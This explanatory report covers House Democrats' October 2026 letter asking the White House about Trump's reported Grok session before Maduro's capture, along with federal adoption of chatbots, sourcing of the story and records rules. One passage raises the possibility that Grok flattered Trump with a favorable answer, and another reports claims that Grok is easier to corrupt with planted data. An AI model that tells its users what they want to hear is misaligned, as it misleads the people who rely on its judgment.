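# House Democrats' request for a White House briefing on AI chatbots, vendors and data security, October to December 2026

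## Congressional oversight and Grok's entry into government before October 2026

On October 28, 2026, Democratic US Representatives Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Robert Garcia of California wrote to President Donald Trump about his reported use of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company. They asked whether he had been taking its advice on official business, told him that the law required the White House to keep its exchanges with chatbots, and requested a closed-door briefing by November 11. The letter (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026) came about twenty months after the first reports of Grok in the federal government, and Democrats had been writing letters about the chatbot for most of that time.

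### What a minority letter can compel

Raskin is the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the House Judiciary Committee, and Garcia holds the same post on the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Ranking members have staff and a public platform, but the chair, who belongs to the majority, decides what the committee investigates. Republicans held the House in autumn 2026, but the November election ended their majority from January 2027, when the next Congress opens. When Raskin and Garcia (2025) wrote to Trump a year earlier about his claims for payment from the Justice Department, they copied in Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of Judiciary.

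Members of Congress can seek information from the executive branch in several ways, which differ mostly in how hard they are to refuse. Any member can send a letter. A briefing is a private session in which officials answer lawmakers' questions without testifying in public. A hearing is a formal committee session, usually open, where witnesses testify for the record. Officials can decline all of these requests unless they are backed by a subpoena, a legally binding order to produce documents or testify. A person who defies a subpoena risks proceedings for contempt of Congress. A House committee can normally issue one only with the majority's consent, so Raskin and Garcia could not do so themselves.

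The Justice Department has gone further and argued that the executive branch owes a ranking member no answer at all. The fullest statement of this view is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (2017), an opinion written for the President's counsel. It argues that the Constitution gives the power to investigate to each house of Congress as a body, and that each house delegates this power to committees and their chairs. On this view, when a chair asks for information, the executive has a constitutional duty to negotiate and to meet Congress's needs as far as it can, and the committee can back the request with a subpoena. Because ranking members have received no such delegation, the opinion concludes that their requests create no duty to negotiate and that nobody can enforce them. Agencies may still reply voluntarily, but the Office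 described a general practice of giving such members only information that is already public or that anyone could obtain under the Freedom of Information Act. It also noted that a voluntary reply can help correct mistaken facts.

This is the executive branch's account of its own obligations, not a court's ruling, and it has plenty of critics. The American Constitution Society (2026), a progressive legal group, argues that every member of Congress is an elected constitutional officer who needs information to do the job, and that administrations of both parties had publicly committed for decades to cooperating with minority requests. Some Republicans objected too. In July 2017, the watchdog group POGO reported, Senator Chuck Grassley, then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, said the White House had assured him it would not follow the Office's reading when members wrote in. But the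 dispute is over whether the executive *ought* to answer. Even POGO, which wants the Justice Department to stop obstructing individual members, says the power to compel comes from the subpoena.

The two lawmakers had experience of requesting information both with and without a subpoena. In a November 2025 letter about the Jeffrey Epstein files, Garcia (2025) could tell the Justice Department to comply at once and call compliance its "legal duty", because the department was under subpoena. Letters without a subpoena tended to produce no results. House Oversight Democrats complained to Attorney General Pam Bondi that her department had not substantively answered any of five letters about the prison transfer of Ghislaine Maxwell, Epstein's associate.

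So the White House could have ignored the October 2026 letter without facing a fine, a contempt proceeding or a court order for doing so. But Raskin and Garcia based their demand to preserve records on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, whose requirements apply to a president whether or not anyone sends a letter.

### The chatbots and their makers

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. A prompt is what the user types or says to it, and the output is its reply. A vendor is an outside company that supplies such a system to a government office. Raskin and Garcia named five chatbots in their letter and made clear that their demand covered others too. All five come from private American companies and were on sale to federal agencies when the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, last updated its price list on November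 25, 2026. GSA publishes the list on *Buy SI*, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI.

| Chatbot | Maker | GSA terms for federal agencies, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | xAI, now SpaceXAI | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Claude | Anthropic | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
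| Gemini | Google | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 |

Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it had bought xAI, the maker of Grok. The deal put the chatbot and Musk's satellite business inside one company ahead of a planned share offering (O'Brien, 2026). SpaceX went public in June, and xAI became SpaceXAI in July (Gizmodo, 2026). SpaceXAI also owns X, the social network into which Musk had built Grok. The Pentagon calls the version it buys "Starshield AI". The account below uses "xAI" because the lawmakers and most of the press still did in 2026.

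The change of owner matters for oversight because SpaceX was already a large defence contractor. A government office that sends prompts to Grok now deals with a company that also sells the government rockets and satellite links.

### 2025: from Musk's cost-cutters to a government-wide offer

The first reports of Grok in government concern the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Musk led early in Trump's second term. In February 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported that a DOGE staff member who also worked at SpaceX had built colleagues an AI assistant that ran on Grok-2, an early version of the model, and was hosting it on a website outside government.

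That report was the first evidence cited in a letter of April 16, 2025 from 48 House Democrats to Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how agencies buy and use AI. The Office of Rep. Don Beyer (2025) published the letter. According to Nextgov's *House Dems demand DOGE ‘immediately terminate’ unauthorized AI use*, Beyer led the letter with Mike Levin and Melanie Stansbury. Neither Raskin nor Robert Garcia signed. The signatories said they supported AI in government if it met existing security and purchasing law, but asked Vought to immediately shut down any system that had not passed an assessment by FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services, or an equivalent review. They also asked the administration not to use AI to decide which civil servants to fire.

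Eleven questions followed, with an answer due by April 25. Several of them anticipate what Raskin and Garcia would ask about the White House eighteen months later:

- Had DOGE or the administration used xAI's models at all?
- Who could see the information that staff had submitted to AI models over the past two months, and with what security clearance?
- How was the administration stopping vendors from training their models on government prompts?
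- Had Musk or DOGE employees used non-public government data to train Grok?

Stansbury had meanwhile introduced a resolution to force the release of documents on DOGE's use of AI. The Justice Department recognises such a demand if a whole chamber passes it, because it then carries that chamber's authority. A member of the minority can introduce a resolution of this kind but needs votes from the majority to pass it.

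A month later, Reuters' *Exclusive-Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns* (2025) made a stronger claim, citing three unnamed people who said that Musk's team was widening its use of Grok to analyse government data. In the version InnovationAus ran as *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*, one of the three described a customised Grok. Reuters also reported that DOGE staff had told Department of Homeland Security officials to use the chatbot although the department had not approved it. The department denied this, and its spokesperson, quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), said that DOGE "hasn't pushed any employees to use any particular tools or products". The denial does not address the broader claim that DOGE itself was running Grok on federal data, which still rests on three anonymous sources.

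From July 2025 the contracts are public, so this account no longer has to rely on anonymous sources. On July 14 xAI announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI awards with the same ceiling. The office said it wanted to draw on the leading American AI companies to develop "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out several steps of a task by itself. Also on July 14, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025), xAI said that any federal department, agency or office could now buy its products through GSA.

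Four days before the announcement, the trade publication FedScoop had found signs in public code on GitHub that GSA's programmers were looking at adding Grok to their AI tools. The code then disappeared from view. Later that month, Garcia, who had just become Oversight's ranking member, and Stephen Lynch, who had held the post before him, wrote to GSA. FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government*, by Rebecca Heilweil, reports that they wanted GSA's communications with xAI and the Defense Department, the full edit history of the deleted code, and the names and financial disclosures of every GSA employee who had helped evaluate xAI's models. They worried that agencies might adopt Grok without the legally required privacy and security checks, to Musk's financial benefit. Other Democrats also objected, including a group of Jewish members who wrote to Defense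 Secretary Pete Hegseth after Grok produced antisemitic posts that month.

In September, GSA (2025) went ahead and announced that each agency could use Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for eighteen months for 42 cents, with xAI engineers to help set them up. It was the longest such deal GSA had signed. The announcement is also one of the clearest statements of why the administration wanted the deal. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran the government's acquisition service, said that broad access to advanced models was necessary for an efficient and accountable government and would help keep Trump's promise that America would win the AI race. GSA added that buying centrally saved taxpayers money and would free agencies from routine administrative work. Musk credited Trump with having "unlocked" xAI's models for every agency. The price was hardly an obstacle to trying Grok. xAI's rivals had similar offers, which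 is some evidence against the charge of favouritism but does not address questions about security.

### 2026: the Pentagon rollout and the civilian agencies

The Pentagon's plans were the most ambitious. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website where its more than three million personnel could use commercial AI, beginning with Google's Gemini. On January 12, 2026, in a speech at SpaceX in South Texas, Hegseth announced that Grok would join it. He promised that leading AI models would soon run on every unclassified and classified network in the department (WYSU, 2026). He said Grok would "go live later this month" (Gizmodo), but it did not go live until the end of August.

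On February 9, six Democratic senators, Jon Ossoff, Chris Van Hollen, Adam Schiff, Richard Durbin, John Hickenlooper and Raphael Warnock, sent Hegseth questions to answer by March 2 (Office of Sen. Jon Ossoff, 2026). They asked what limits the department had set on AI, whether it had compared Grok with other chatbots or reviewed Grok's record before the announcement, and how it would protect service members' data. Their fourth question was the closest to the October letter's concern with outside access. In it, they asked whether X or any third party would be able to see the department's prompts, outputs and logs, and what would stop SpaceX, which now owns xAI and is itself a defence contractor, from seeing them.

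The same month, shortly after users had got Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, a coalition of civic groups wrote to OMB for the third time. The FedScoop article *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) put the coalition at more than 30 groups, while the text Public Citizen published as *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok* has 30 signatories. The lawmakers had mostly asked for information, but the groups wanted OMB to suspend Grok under the GSA deal, investigate how it had been included, and release the safety tests. They based their main argument on the administration's own rules. Trump's Executive Order 14319 requires AI bought by the government to be truth-seeking and neutral, and OMB's guidance tells agencies to stop using a system if they cannot reduce its serious risks. The groups told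 Decrypt that OMB had not replied to their letters of August and October 2025.

OMB, GSA and the Pentagon may have sent substantive answers to the congressional letters from the 48 House members, from Garcia and Lynch, and from the six senators, but neither the agencies nor the lawmakers appear to have released any. Grok remained available to the government, and the Pentagon continued with its plans to use it.

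In late February the news site Axios reported another agreement, to let Grok into the Pentagon's classified systems. In a March 15 letter about the agreement, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that a classified National Security Agency review had found security problems in Grok that other models did not have, and that people in government who had examined Grok thought it easier to corrupt with planted data. Warren asked for the agreement, the department's communications with Musk and xAI about it, and an explanation of what would keep Grok from leaking military information. The claims about Grok's security are serious, but they come from unnamed sources describing reviews that the government has not published.

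Grok appeared on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, the same day as ChatGPT. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, said it had cleared the product for Impact Level 5. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* explains that this level covers sensitive, nonpublic information that is not classified. The suggested uses were routine, such as market research for purchasing staff and supply chain work for logisticians. The August launch alone therefore does not show whether Grok was running on classified networks, which is what had alarmed Warren.

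The department argued that having several chatbots kept it from depending on any one supplier. It had some reason to worry about that, because Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, the Pentagon had insisted on any lawful use, and Claude never joined the site. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, made a simpler argument for the Pentagon's own news service, that staff could now get a second and a third opinion. Hegseth had told the workforce in December that AI "should be your teammate", and by August 1.7 million people had used the site, though most of that was before Grok arrived.

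Civilian agencies moved more cautiously. They must publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. In March 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal workforce, listed Grok as a tool in regular use, according to FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure*. The Treasury said its software engineers were testing Grok as one replacement for Anthropic's coding tool, after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Health and Human Services listed Grok for scheduling social media posts and writing first drafts of documents. The Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was testing it for general questions and summaries. By October the Agriculture Department was sponsoring xAI's bid for a high-level FedRAMP authorisation, Wilkinson reported.

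Although the list of agencies is long, they made little use of Grok. In May 2026, Satter and Alper reported for Reuters that they had found more than 400 examples of AI use that named a vendor in the inventories for 2025. Three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for OpenAI's technology. Federal employees and contracting experts also told them that Grok was little used. In July, the Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, told FedScoop that the department would probably not add Grok to its main set of AI tools, because hardly anyone had asked for it.

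The inventories do undercount, because they leave out the Defense Department, national security uses and most research, and the 2025 editions predate much of what happened in 2026. They can also miss publicly visible uses. Health and Human Services put Grok on RealFood.gov, a public website promoting its dietary advice, but FedScoop found no mention of it in the department's inventory. Even so, such omissions don't easily explain a gap as wide as three to 234.

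None of these records shows which chatbots, if any, the President and his advisers use. Any federal office could accept the GSA offer, but the offer does not show which offices did, and an agency's licence for drafting documents or testing code is not evidence of what the Oval Office uses. The absence of a contract would also be weak evidence that they do not use chatbots, since anyone with a phone can open one. Raskin and Garcia relied on press reports about Trump's own use of Grok, and they began their letter by asking him whether the reports were true.

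## The reported Grok session in the Oval Office, December 2025

Raskin and Garcia cited two articles about the session. One was Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built* (2026), a long profile of Trump that TIME published on October 1, and the other was TechCrunch's write-up of that profile. Three paragraphs of the profile deal with Grok, and Goddard's *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026) reprinted them the same evening.

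According to those paragraphs, Musk returned to the Oval Office in December 2025 for a "clandestine" meeting, and Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and his legacy. Trump also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and very unpopular dictator and that many people would probably celebrate if he fell. The next month Trump ordered the capture, crowds celebrated, and Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

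Musk had left his government job at DOGE about seven months before the meeting. If the account is right, the President spent hours using a commercial product while its owner was visiting him.

### Who told TIME what

The sourcing differs from one detail to the next. Some of it became clearer on October 30, when TIME published a follow-up about the lawmakers' letter, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026).

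| Detail | Source TIME gave |
|---|---|
| Musk met Trump in the Oval Office in December 2025 | None on October 1; stated as fact |
| Trump questioned Grok for hours about his presidency and legacy | None on October 1; an official who was present, on October 30 |
| Trump asked how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture | None on October 1; stated as fact |
| Grok's answer | "The official present" |
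| Trump's admiration for Grok | Unnamed "officials", who may or may not have been in the room |

The same witness may well have supplied the first four details. The account of Grok's answer rests on one anonymous official's memory of a conversation about ten months earlier. No one has published Grok's words. The letter from House Judiciary Democrats quotes "deeply unpopular dictator" as Grok's advice, but the phrase is Cortellessa's paraphrase of the official.

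By the end of October no named person appears to have confirmed or denied any of this. Cortellessa interviewed Trump for 75 minutes for the profile, but it included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the Grok exchange, according to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026). When the letter came out, a White House official told Politico that the White House keeps all the records the law requires, as quoted in Kimmins's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* (2026). That statement does not address whether the session happened. The lack of a denial is weak evidence that something like it did, since a false story would have been easy to deny. It is not evidence that the official who recounted Grok's answer remembered it correctly.

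### The session and the Venezuela operation

The session took place in the middle of a military campaign:

- Early September 2025: US forces begin attacking boats that Trump says are smuggling drugs. Fortune (2026) counted at least 36 known strikes in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific by late January, which had killed at least 117 people. Only one of them came after Maduro's capture.
- December 2025: The United States starts seizing Venezuelan oil tankers, as Zhang (2026), in *Trump Used Grok to Help Talk Him Into Illegal Invasion of Venezuela*, recalled.
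- December 2025, day unknown: Trump reportedly questions Grok during Musk's visit.
- January 3, 2026: US forces attack Venezuela and capture Maduro. Trump announces a "large-scale strike".
- January 5, 2026: Federal agents take Maduro, in handcuffs, to a court in Manhattan.
- October 1, 2026: TIME reports the session.

Cortellessa dates Trump's order to January, but an order comes at the end of planning, and the exact day of the session would help show how far the planning had got. Trump reportedly asked what would happen if the United States captured Maduro, so he already had a capture in mind and did not get the idea from Grok.

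### Whether Grok "encouraged" the operation

The word "encouraged" comes from TechCrunch, whose headline, as the letter's footnotes give it, was that Grok had "Reportedly Encouraged Trump to Capture Venezuela's President". TIME's three paragraphs do not use it. Other outlets repeated or strengthened the claim, but none of the articles cited here offered a second witness. In the Daily Beast, Tomazin (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, made the stronger claim in the headline, but the article told only TIME's story. A Turkish report, Odoğlu (2026), in *Trump'ın Venezuela operasyonunun perde arkası*, credited TechCrunch with the news and relayed a claim that Trump had given the green light after Grok's favourable reply. In Ukraine, Сизов (2026), in *Стало відомо, що Grok підбурював Трампа до захоплення президента Венесуели*, used a verb closer to "incited".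 Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026) left the matter as a question. By October 29 Kimmins was writing that earlier reporting had suggested Trump's "sessions", now in the plural, "inspired" the operation.

The lawmakers' wording also shifted within a single letter. The letter opens by asking whether Trump has "actually been soliciting advice" from Grok. On the second page, where Raskin and Garcia accuse him of bypassing Congress's power to declare war, they write that "you consulted Grok" on the military deployment. Their press release, *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s* (House Oversight Democrats, 2026), attributes the consultation to "reports". "Consulted" is defensible, because a president would want to know the likely public reaction before such an operation. But TIME did not report that Trump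 asked Grok whether, when or how to proceed.

This matters because a president who asks a chatbot to predict how Venezuelans would react still has to weigh the answer against the danger to troops, the law and the aftermath, while asking "should I capture Maduro?" invites the chatbot to weigh all of that and suggest a decision.

A prediction can still influence a decision, which is why presidents ask for intelligence estimates. If Trump was hesitating because he feared a hostile public, being told that people would celebrate would have removed one reason to hesitate. Zhang also pointed to chatbots' reputation for flattering their users. If Trump sounded keen on the idea, Grok might have given him a favorable answer for that reason.

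However, the case for a large role is weak. The strikes had already been going on for three months, and Maduro's unpopularity was well known in Washington. Even Trump's admiration is little evidence of cause. TIME mentions it after the celebrations, so the officials may have meant that he was impressed because the prediction had come true, which was long after he gave the order.

AFP, the French news agency, reported that "no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation", in a story The Korea Times carried as *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). That is a fair reading of TIME's account, though "determined" leaves room for a smaller influence. Evidence of that might be an aide who heard Trump cite Grok's answer while discussing the raid, or a note of a meeting in which it came up, but nobody has reported either.

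It is also hard to say how good the prediction was. Raskin and Garcia wrote of celebrations by exiled Venezuelans in the United States, while TIME's follow-up placed the celebrations in Venezuela, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Real and fake footage also circulated together online. *How an information vacuum about Maduro’s capture was filled with deepfakes* (2026), an article posted by MCAC, a Maryland state intelligence centre, describes AI-generated images of the capture and misleading videos of Venezuelans celebrating, some of which drew millions of views. The Daily Beast reported that Musk, who congratulated Trump on the capture, fell for a fake celebration video.

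The reported answer also covered only the first reaction. Nine months later Maduro was fighting drug-trafficking charges in federal court, and Venezuelans had not yet had a free election, as Tomazin pointed out. Trump, however, told TIME that Venezuela was proof of what American power could do, now that Maduro was gone and his successor, Delcy Rodríguez, had brought the country closer to Washington. None of this bears on whether many Venezuelans were glad to see Maduro go, which is all Trump reportedly asked.

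### Other reports of chatbot use

There is little other reporting on Trump's own use of chatbots. On the day of the TIME article, the journalist Charlie Warzel wrote that he had long wanted to know whether and how Trump used them. His remark appears beneath a link to the story that a Drudge Retort user posted under the title *Trump Consulted Musk's Grok Before Abducting Venezuela's President* (reinheitsgebot, 2026). Although Warzel knew how rare such evidence was, he too read it as showing that Grok had influenced Trump, describing the chatbot as "arguably leading Trump into war".

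There is much stronger evidence that Trump is enthusiastic about AI in general. He posts AI-generated pictures of himself on his Truth Social account, Tomazin noted, and he hosted Musk and other technology executives at the White House two days before the TIME article appeared. But sharing a generated picture is very different from asking a chatbot about a military operation. The lawmakers' letter also refers to chatbot use by Trump's "closest advisors", whereas TIME's paragraphs describe only his own. An earlier Scientific American article, *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, called the administration "increasingly reliant" on Grok, but went on to mention DOGE, whose use of the chatbot was already public.

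Two reports about military use of chatbots are easy to confuse with the Oval Office story. In February 2026 the Guardian reported an allegation that the military had used Anthropic's Claude during the raid on Maduro (Christou (2026), in *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction*). Press reports thus link the raid itself to a competitor of Grok. Сизов reports that in June the Pentagon's AI chief said the military had used Grok in striking targets during the war with Iran. The Stochastic Parrot's *Time reports Trump spent hours consulting Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the coverage, names the official as Cameron Stanley and describes a sworn declaration. According to its summary of a Middle East Eye article, Stanley stated that targeting work derived from Grok had supported the use of 2,000 munitions in 96 hours. No named official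 has confirmed the Oval Office session on the record, and Stanley's statement concerns a different war and does not cover what Trump asked in December.

### The device, the version and the log

TIME did not report who entered the prompts or what device Grok was running on, and much of what Raskin and Garcia later wanted to know depends on such details. Trump may have typed the prompts, spoken them aloud, or had Musk or an aide enter them. Grok could have been running on Musk's phone, Trump's phone, or a White House computer.

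The account probably matters more than the device, because a conversation's history normally stays with the account used. If Musk had signed in to his own account, the White House might have no copy unless somebody made one, and the only record would be on his company's systems.

No one has said which version of Grok it was, either. It may have been one of the models in the GSA deal, but a visitor's phone could have run a consumer version or something xAI had not released. It was probably not the Pentagon's version, because Hegseth announced that only after the raid. The version affects how reliable the answer was. A chatbot that can search the web may draw on that day's news, but otherwise it has to rely on older training data. On the day of Maduro's capture, WIRED asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT and Perplexity answered firmly that it had not happened, as quoted in Slashdot's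 *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. xAI had also been adjusting how Grok handled political subjects during 2025. For these reasons, asking Grok the same question today would be a poor way to check the official's account.

A log of the session would be a much better check. It would contain the exact prompts and outputs and probably the date, which would help establish when the session took place relative to the planning of the raid. But nobody has said publicly whether a log survives. Someone could have deleted the conversation or used a setting that does not save it. The Presidential Records Act governs whether the White House had to keep a copy.

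The last unknown is whether anyone gave Grok classified information. The one question that TIME reported contained no troop numbers or dates, and members of the public were asking Grok about Venezuela and the boat strikes in the same period, according to an Atlantic article that Сизов cites. A question about capturing Maduro would hardly have stood out among those prompts. But a reader who knew that the President was asking would have learned that he was considering a capture weeks before it happened. The session reportedly lasted hours, and nobody has said what else Trump told Grok about Venezuela, or whether he mentioned the forces, places or timing involved.

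## What the letter of October 28, 2026 asked for

The letter began with one sentence asking Trump about Grok's advice and another giving notice to preserve prompts and outputs. It also requested a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on November 11 and included a long list of topics for it.

### The question and the preservation notice

The question is narrower than the rest of the letter because it concerns only Trump and Grok. It also depends on the word "advice", so a White House lawyer could justify answering no by arguing that Trump had asked Grok to predict public opinion in Venezuela and had not sought its advice. A question about whether he had used any chatbot for any official purpose would have been harder to sidestep. The briefing request partly makes up for this because it covers his use of AI in general.

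The lawmakers base the duty to preserve records on the Presidential Records Act, so by their own argument it doesn't depend on Trump's answer, even though the notice begins with "If so". They had reason to remind him of the Act, which the administration wanted declared unconstitutional. In August, they had helped lead a group of members in filing a court brief to defend it (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2026).

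The notice covers more people than the question does. In the text House Judiciary Democrats published, it applies to chatbot prompts from the President, his staff and his advisers in the Executive Office of the President (the offices that directly support him), as well as to the chatbots' outputs. It names Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, but the list begins with "including, but not limited to", so other chatbots are covered too.

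The notice applies only to prompts that someone submitted while carrying out "constitutional, statutory, or other official or ceremonial duties", a phrase the lawmakers took from the Act. A request for help with a toast at a state dinner would presumably qualify. The notice does not cover prompts from the Pentagon or other agencies, although two of the lawmakers' examples of AI error came from the military.

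It is less clear whether the notice covers Musk, since the lawmakers call him Trump's "former advisor". If Trump dictated the questions and Musk typed them on his own phone, on a literal reading nobody covered by the notice submitted a prompt. But the Act's definition, which Raskin and Garcia quote in a footnote, also includes material that the President receives, so Grok's answers might still count.

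They also sent the notice only to the President. A year earlier, Garcia and Subramanyam (2025) had written directly to the chief financial officer of X Corp., the company behind Musk's social network. They told him that they were investigating the administration's use of unauthorised messaging platforms for government business, and that the company must not "alter, delete, destroy, or otherwise dispose of" anything that might be relevant. Such a letter does not bind a company as a subpoena would, but if the company later deletes records, it is harder to believe that it did so innocently.

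Raskin and Garcia announced no similar notice to xAI in October 2026, which could turn out to be the letter's largest practical gap. If the December session ran on Musk's account, the only log could disappear from xAI's servers even if the White House preserved all its records.

### The briefing topics

Reporters and the lawmakers' press office summarised the topics differently. Wilkinson listed six topics and wrote that the lawmakers wanted to discuss them with a White House representative. The AFP story in The Korea Times added the limits on classified information. Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026) added the training of models on government prompts and the presence of outsiders such as Musk. The press release from House Oversight Democrats was more general and described policies on the "preservation, security and monitoring" of prompts and outputs.

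| Topic | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| The President's use of AI | The Korea Times; House Oversight Democrats |
| Outsiders present while he used it | Tech Times UK |
| Retention of prompts and outputs | Wilkinson; The Korea Times; House Oversight Democrats; Tech Times UK |
| Vendor contracts | Wilkinson; Tech Times UK |
| Vendors' training of models on government prompts | Tech Times UK |
| Systems for detecting non-compliance | Wilkinson; House Oversight Democrats, as "monitoring" |
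| Cybersecurity safeguards | Wilkinson; The Korea Times; House Oversight Democrats, as "security"; Tech Times UK |
| Limits on entering classified information | The Korea Times; Tech Times UK |
| Data access controls and third-party access | Wilkinson; The Korea Times; Tech Times UK |
| Past incidents | Wilkinson |

By this count, the letter made ten briefing demands. Rohan Paul also counted ten in an X post that Tech Times UK reproduced, though the number depends on how one divides them.

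A full answer on **the President's use of AI** would first cover whether the December session took place, on what day, on whose device and account, and what Trump asked. It would then include which chatbots he and his advisers use for official work, how often, and who enters the prompts. The lawmakers would also need to know what he does with the answers. Having a chatbot tidy up a speech is much less risky than asking it about a planned military operation.

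The question about outsiders is related to this one because anyone sitting beside Trump could read the screen, however secure the software was. To answer it, the White House would have to name the people in the room. Musk's presence is the obvious concern, but the question also covers any other visitor.

On **retention**, officials would have to produce a policy that covers chatbots specifically. They would have to explain how it works in practice, including whether the system saves each conversation automatically or an aide has to copy it, and whether the policy covers personal phones and chats that a user has set to delete themselves. According to Wilkinson, the National Archives tells agencies to keep AI material that they rely on for decisions or official business, but lets them judge when a use has gone beyond personal convenience. The White House would also need to say who makes that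 judgement about the President's prompts.

In April 2026, thirteen Senate Democrats warned the White House counsel that a new policy on presidential records could allow the administration to "unlawfully destroy important records" (Bruggeman and Charalambous, 2026, *Senate Democrats press White House over loosened record-keeping policy*). Because the Grok session came before that warning, a complete answer would include the rules in force in December 2025, the current rules, and whether a log of the session still exists.

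**Vendor contracts** may be the easiest way to find out which chatbots the White House has officially adopted. Officials could list each agreement, the office that signed it and the version of the product it covers. They could also provide the kinds of details that Senator Schatz's office requested earlier about GSA's plans for buying AI. Schatz asked whether vendors would charge by usage or by the number of users, whether any had offered a free trial, and how GSA would avoid becoming dependent on a product it had tried for free.

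Congress can learn very little from Grok's price of 42 cents per agency. The data terms matter more, including whether the vendor may train future models on what officials type. To explain those terms, the White House would have to provide the contract language and say whether the vendor had already used any prompts in training. There might also have been no contract. If Trump used a personal account, or Musk's, the company's ordinary consumer terms probably applied, and a briefing on the White House's official agreements would not cover the session that prompted the letter.

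**Systems for detecting non-compliance** are the tools and checks that reveal when someone has broken the rules, for example by opening an unapproved chatbot or pasting restricted text into an approved one. A useful briefing would cover what the White House monitors, who reviews the alerts, how many violations they have found and what happened to the people responsible. It would also have to address gaps in monitoring, since software that monitors a White House network can't detect a prompt sent from a visitor's phone over a mobile connection. And a junior security official who noticed the President using an unapproved chatbot might not feel able to tell him to stop.

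For **cybersecurity**, officials could start by saying whether each product had passed a FedRAMP assessment or an equivalent review, and whether the White House used the version that had passed. But that alone would not answer the concerns other lawmakers had already raised about Grok. In March, Warren wrote that it was unclear what assurances xAI had given the Defense Department about security safeguards and data handling, and whether the department had evaluated them before reportedly letting Grok into classified systems. Congress would want to see both the assurances vendors gave the White House and evidence that the government had tested them.

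Limits on **classified information** may not restrain Trump in the same way as White House staff. A rule might forbid staff to enter secrets into a commercial chatbot, and software might block them, but presidents set most classification rules by executive order and have wide power to declassify. A full answer would cover whether Trump follows the staff rule anyway, as well as information that is sensitive but not marked classified, such as the fact that a president is thinking about capturing a foreign leader. Holding the briefing in private would help somewhat, but officials can discuss classified details only in a secure room with people entitled to hear them.

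The last large topic is **access**. The lawmakers asked which White House staff can open the President's conversations and whether the system records each time they do. They also asked about access by "outside companies", in AFP's description, or by vendors, subcontractors and outside parties, in Paul's post. Neither description names xAI, and neither do the first two pages of the letter, which refer to Grok as Musk's chatbot. The senators who wrote to Hegseth in February asked more directly about access by "X or any third party" (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

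The general wording helps because it also covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and any contractors they use, but it makes a vague reply easier. The White House could say that vendors have "appropriate access controls" without saying whether Musk, or an employee acting for him, could look up what the President had typed. To answer properly, officials would have to name each company with access and explain what its employees can see and under what conditions.

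The lawmakers wanted to hear about **past incidents** involving chatbots that had raised concerns. The White House could meet this request with a dated list of the products involved, the information exposed and what officials did in each case. If it reported no incidents, the value of that answer would depend on its detection systems, because it would have no violations to report if it did not look for them.

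### What Raskin and Garcia did not request

The lawmakers' press release describes only a call to preserve Trump's conversations with Grok and a request for a briefing. The lawmakers may well have wanted the conversations, but neither Wilkinson nor AFP reported a demand for copies. Some headlines made the letter sound more ambitious than it was, including Political Wire's *Democrats Want Trump's Conversations with Grok* (2026) and, a little more strongly, Wilkins's *Democrats Trying to Get Hold of Trump's Grok Conversations* (2026).

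Raskin and Garcia had asked for more in other disputes. CBS News' *2 top House Democrats ask for records on Trump's request* describes their request for copies of Trump's claims for about $230 million from the Justice Department. In another letter about the department's tracking of searches by members of Congress, they put numbered questions to Attorney General Pam Bondi and demanded a full list of the members affected. In October 2026 they seem to have wanted mostly spoken answers, except perhaps about past incidents, on which Wilkinson reported a request for "information".

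The House Democrats also did not ask for Trump, Musk or anyone from xAI to appear. They did not request public testimony, so the public would learn only what people at the briefing chose to repeat.

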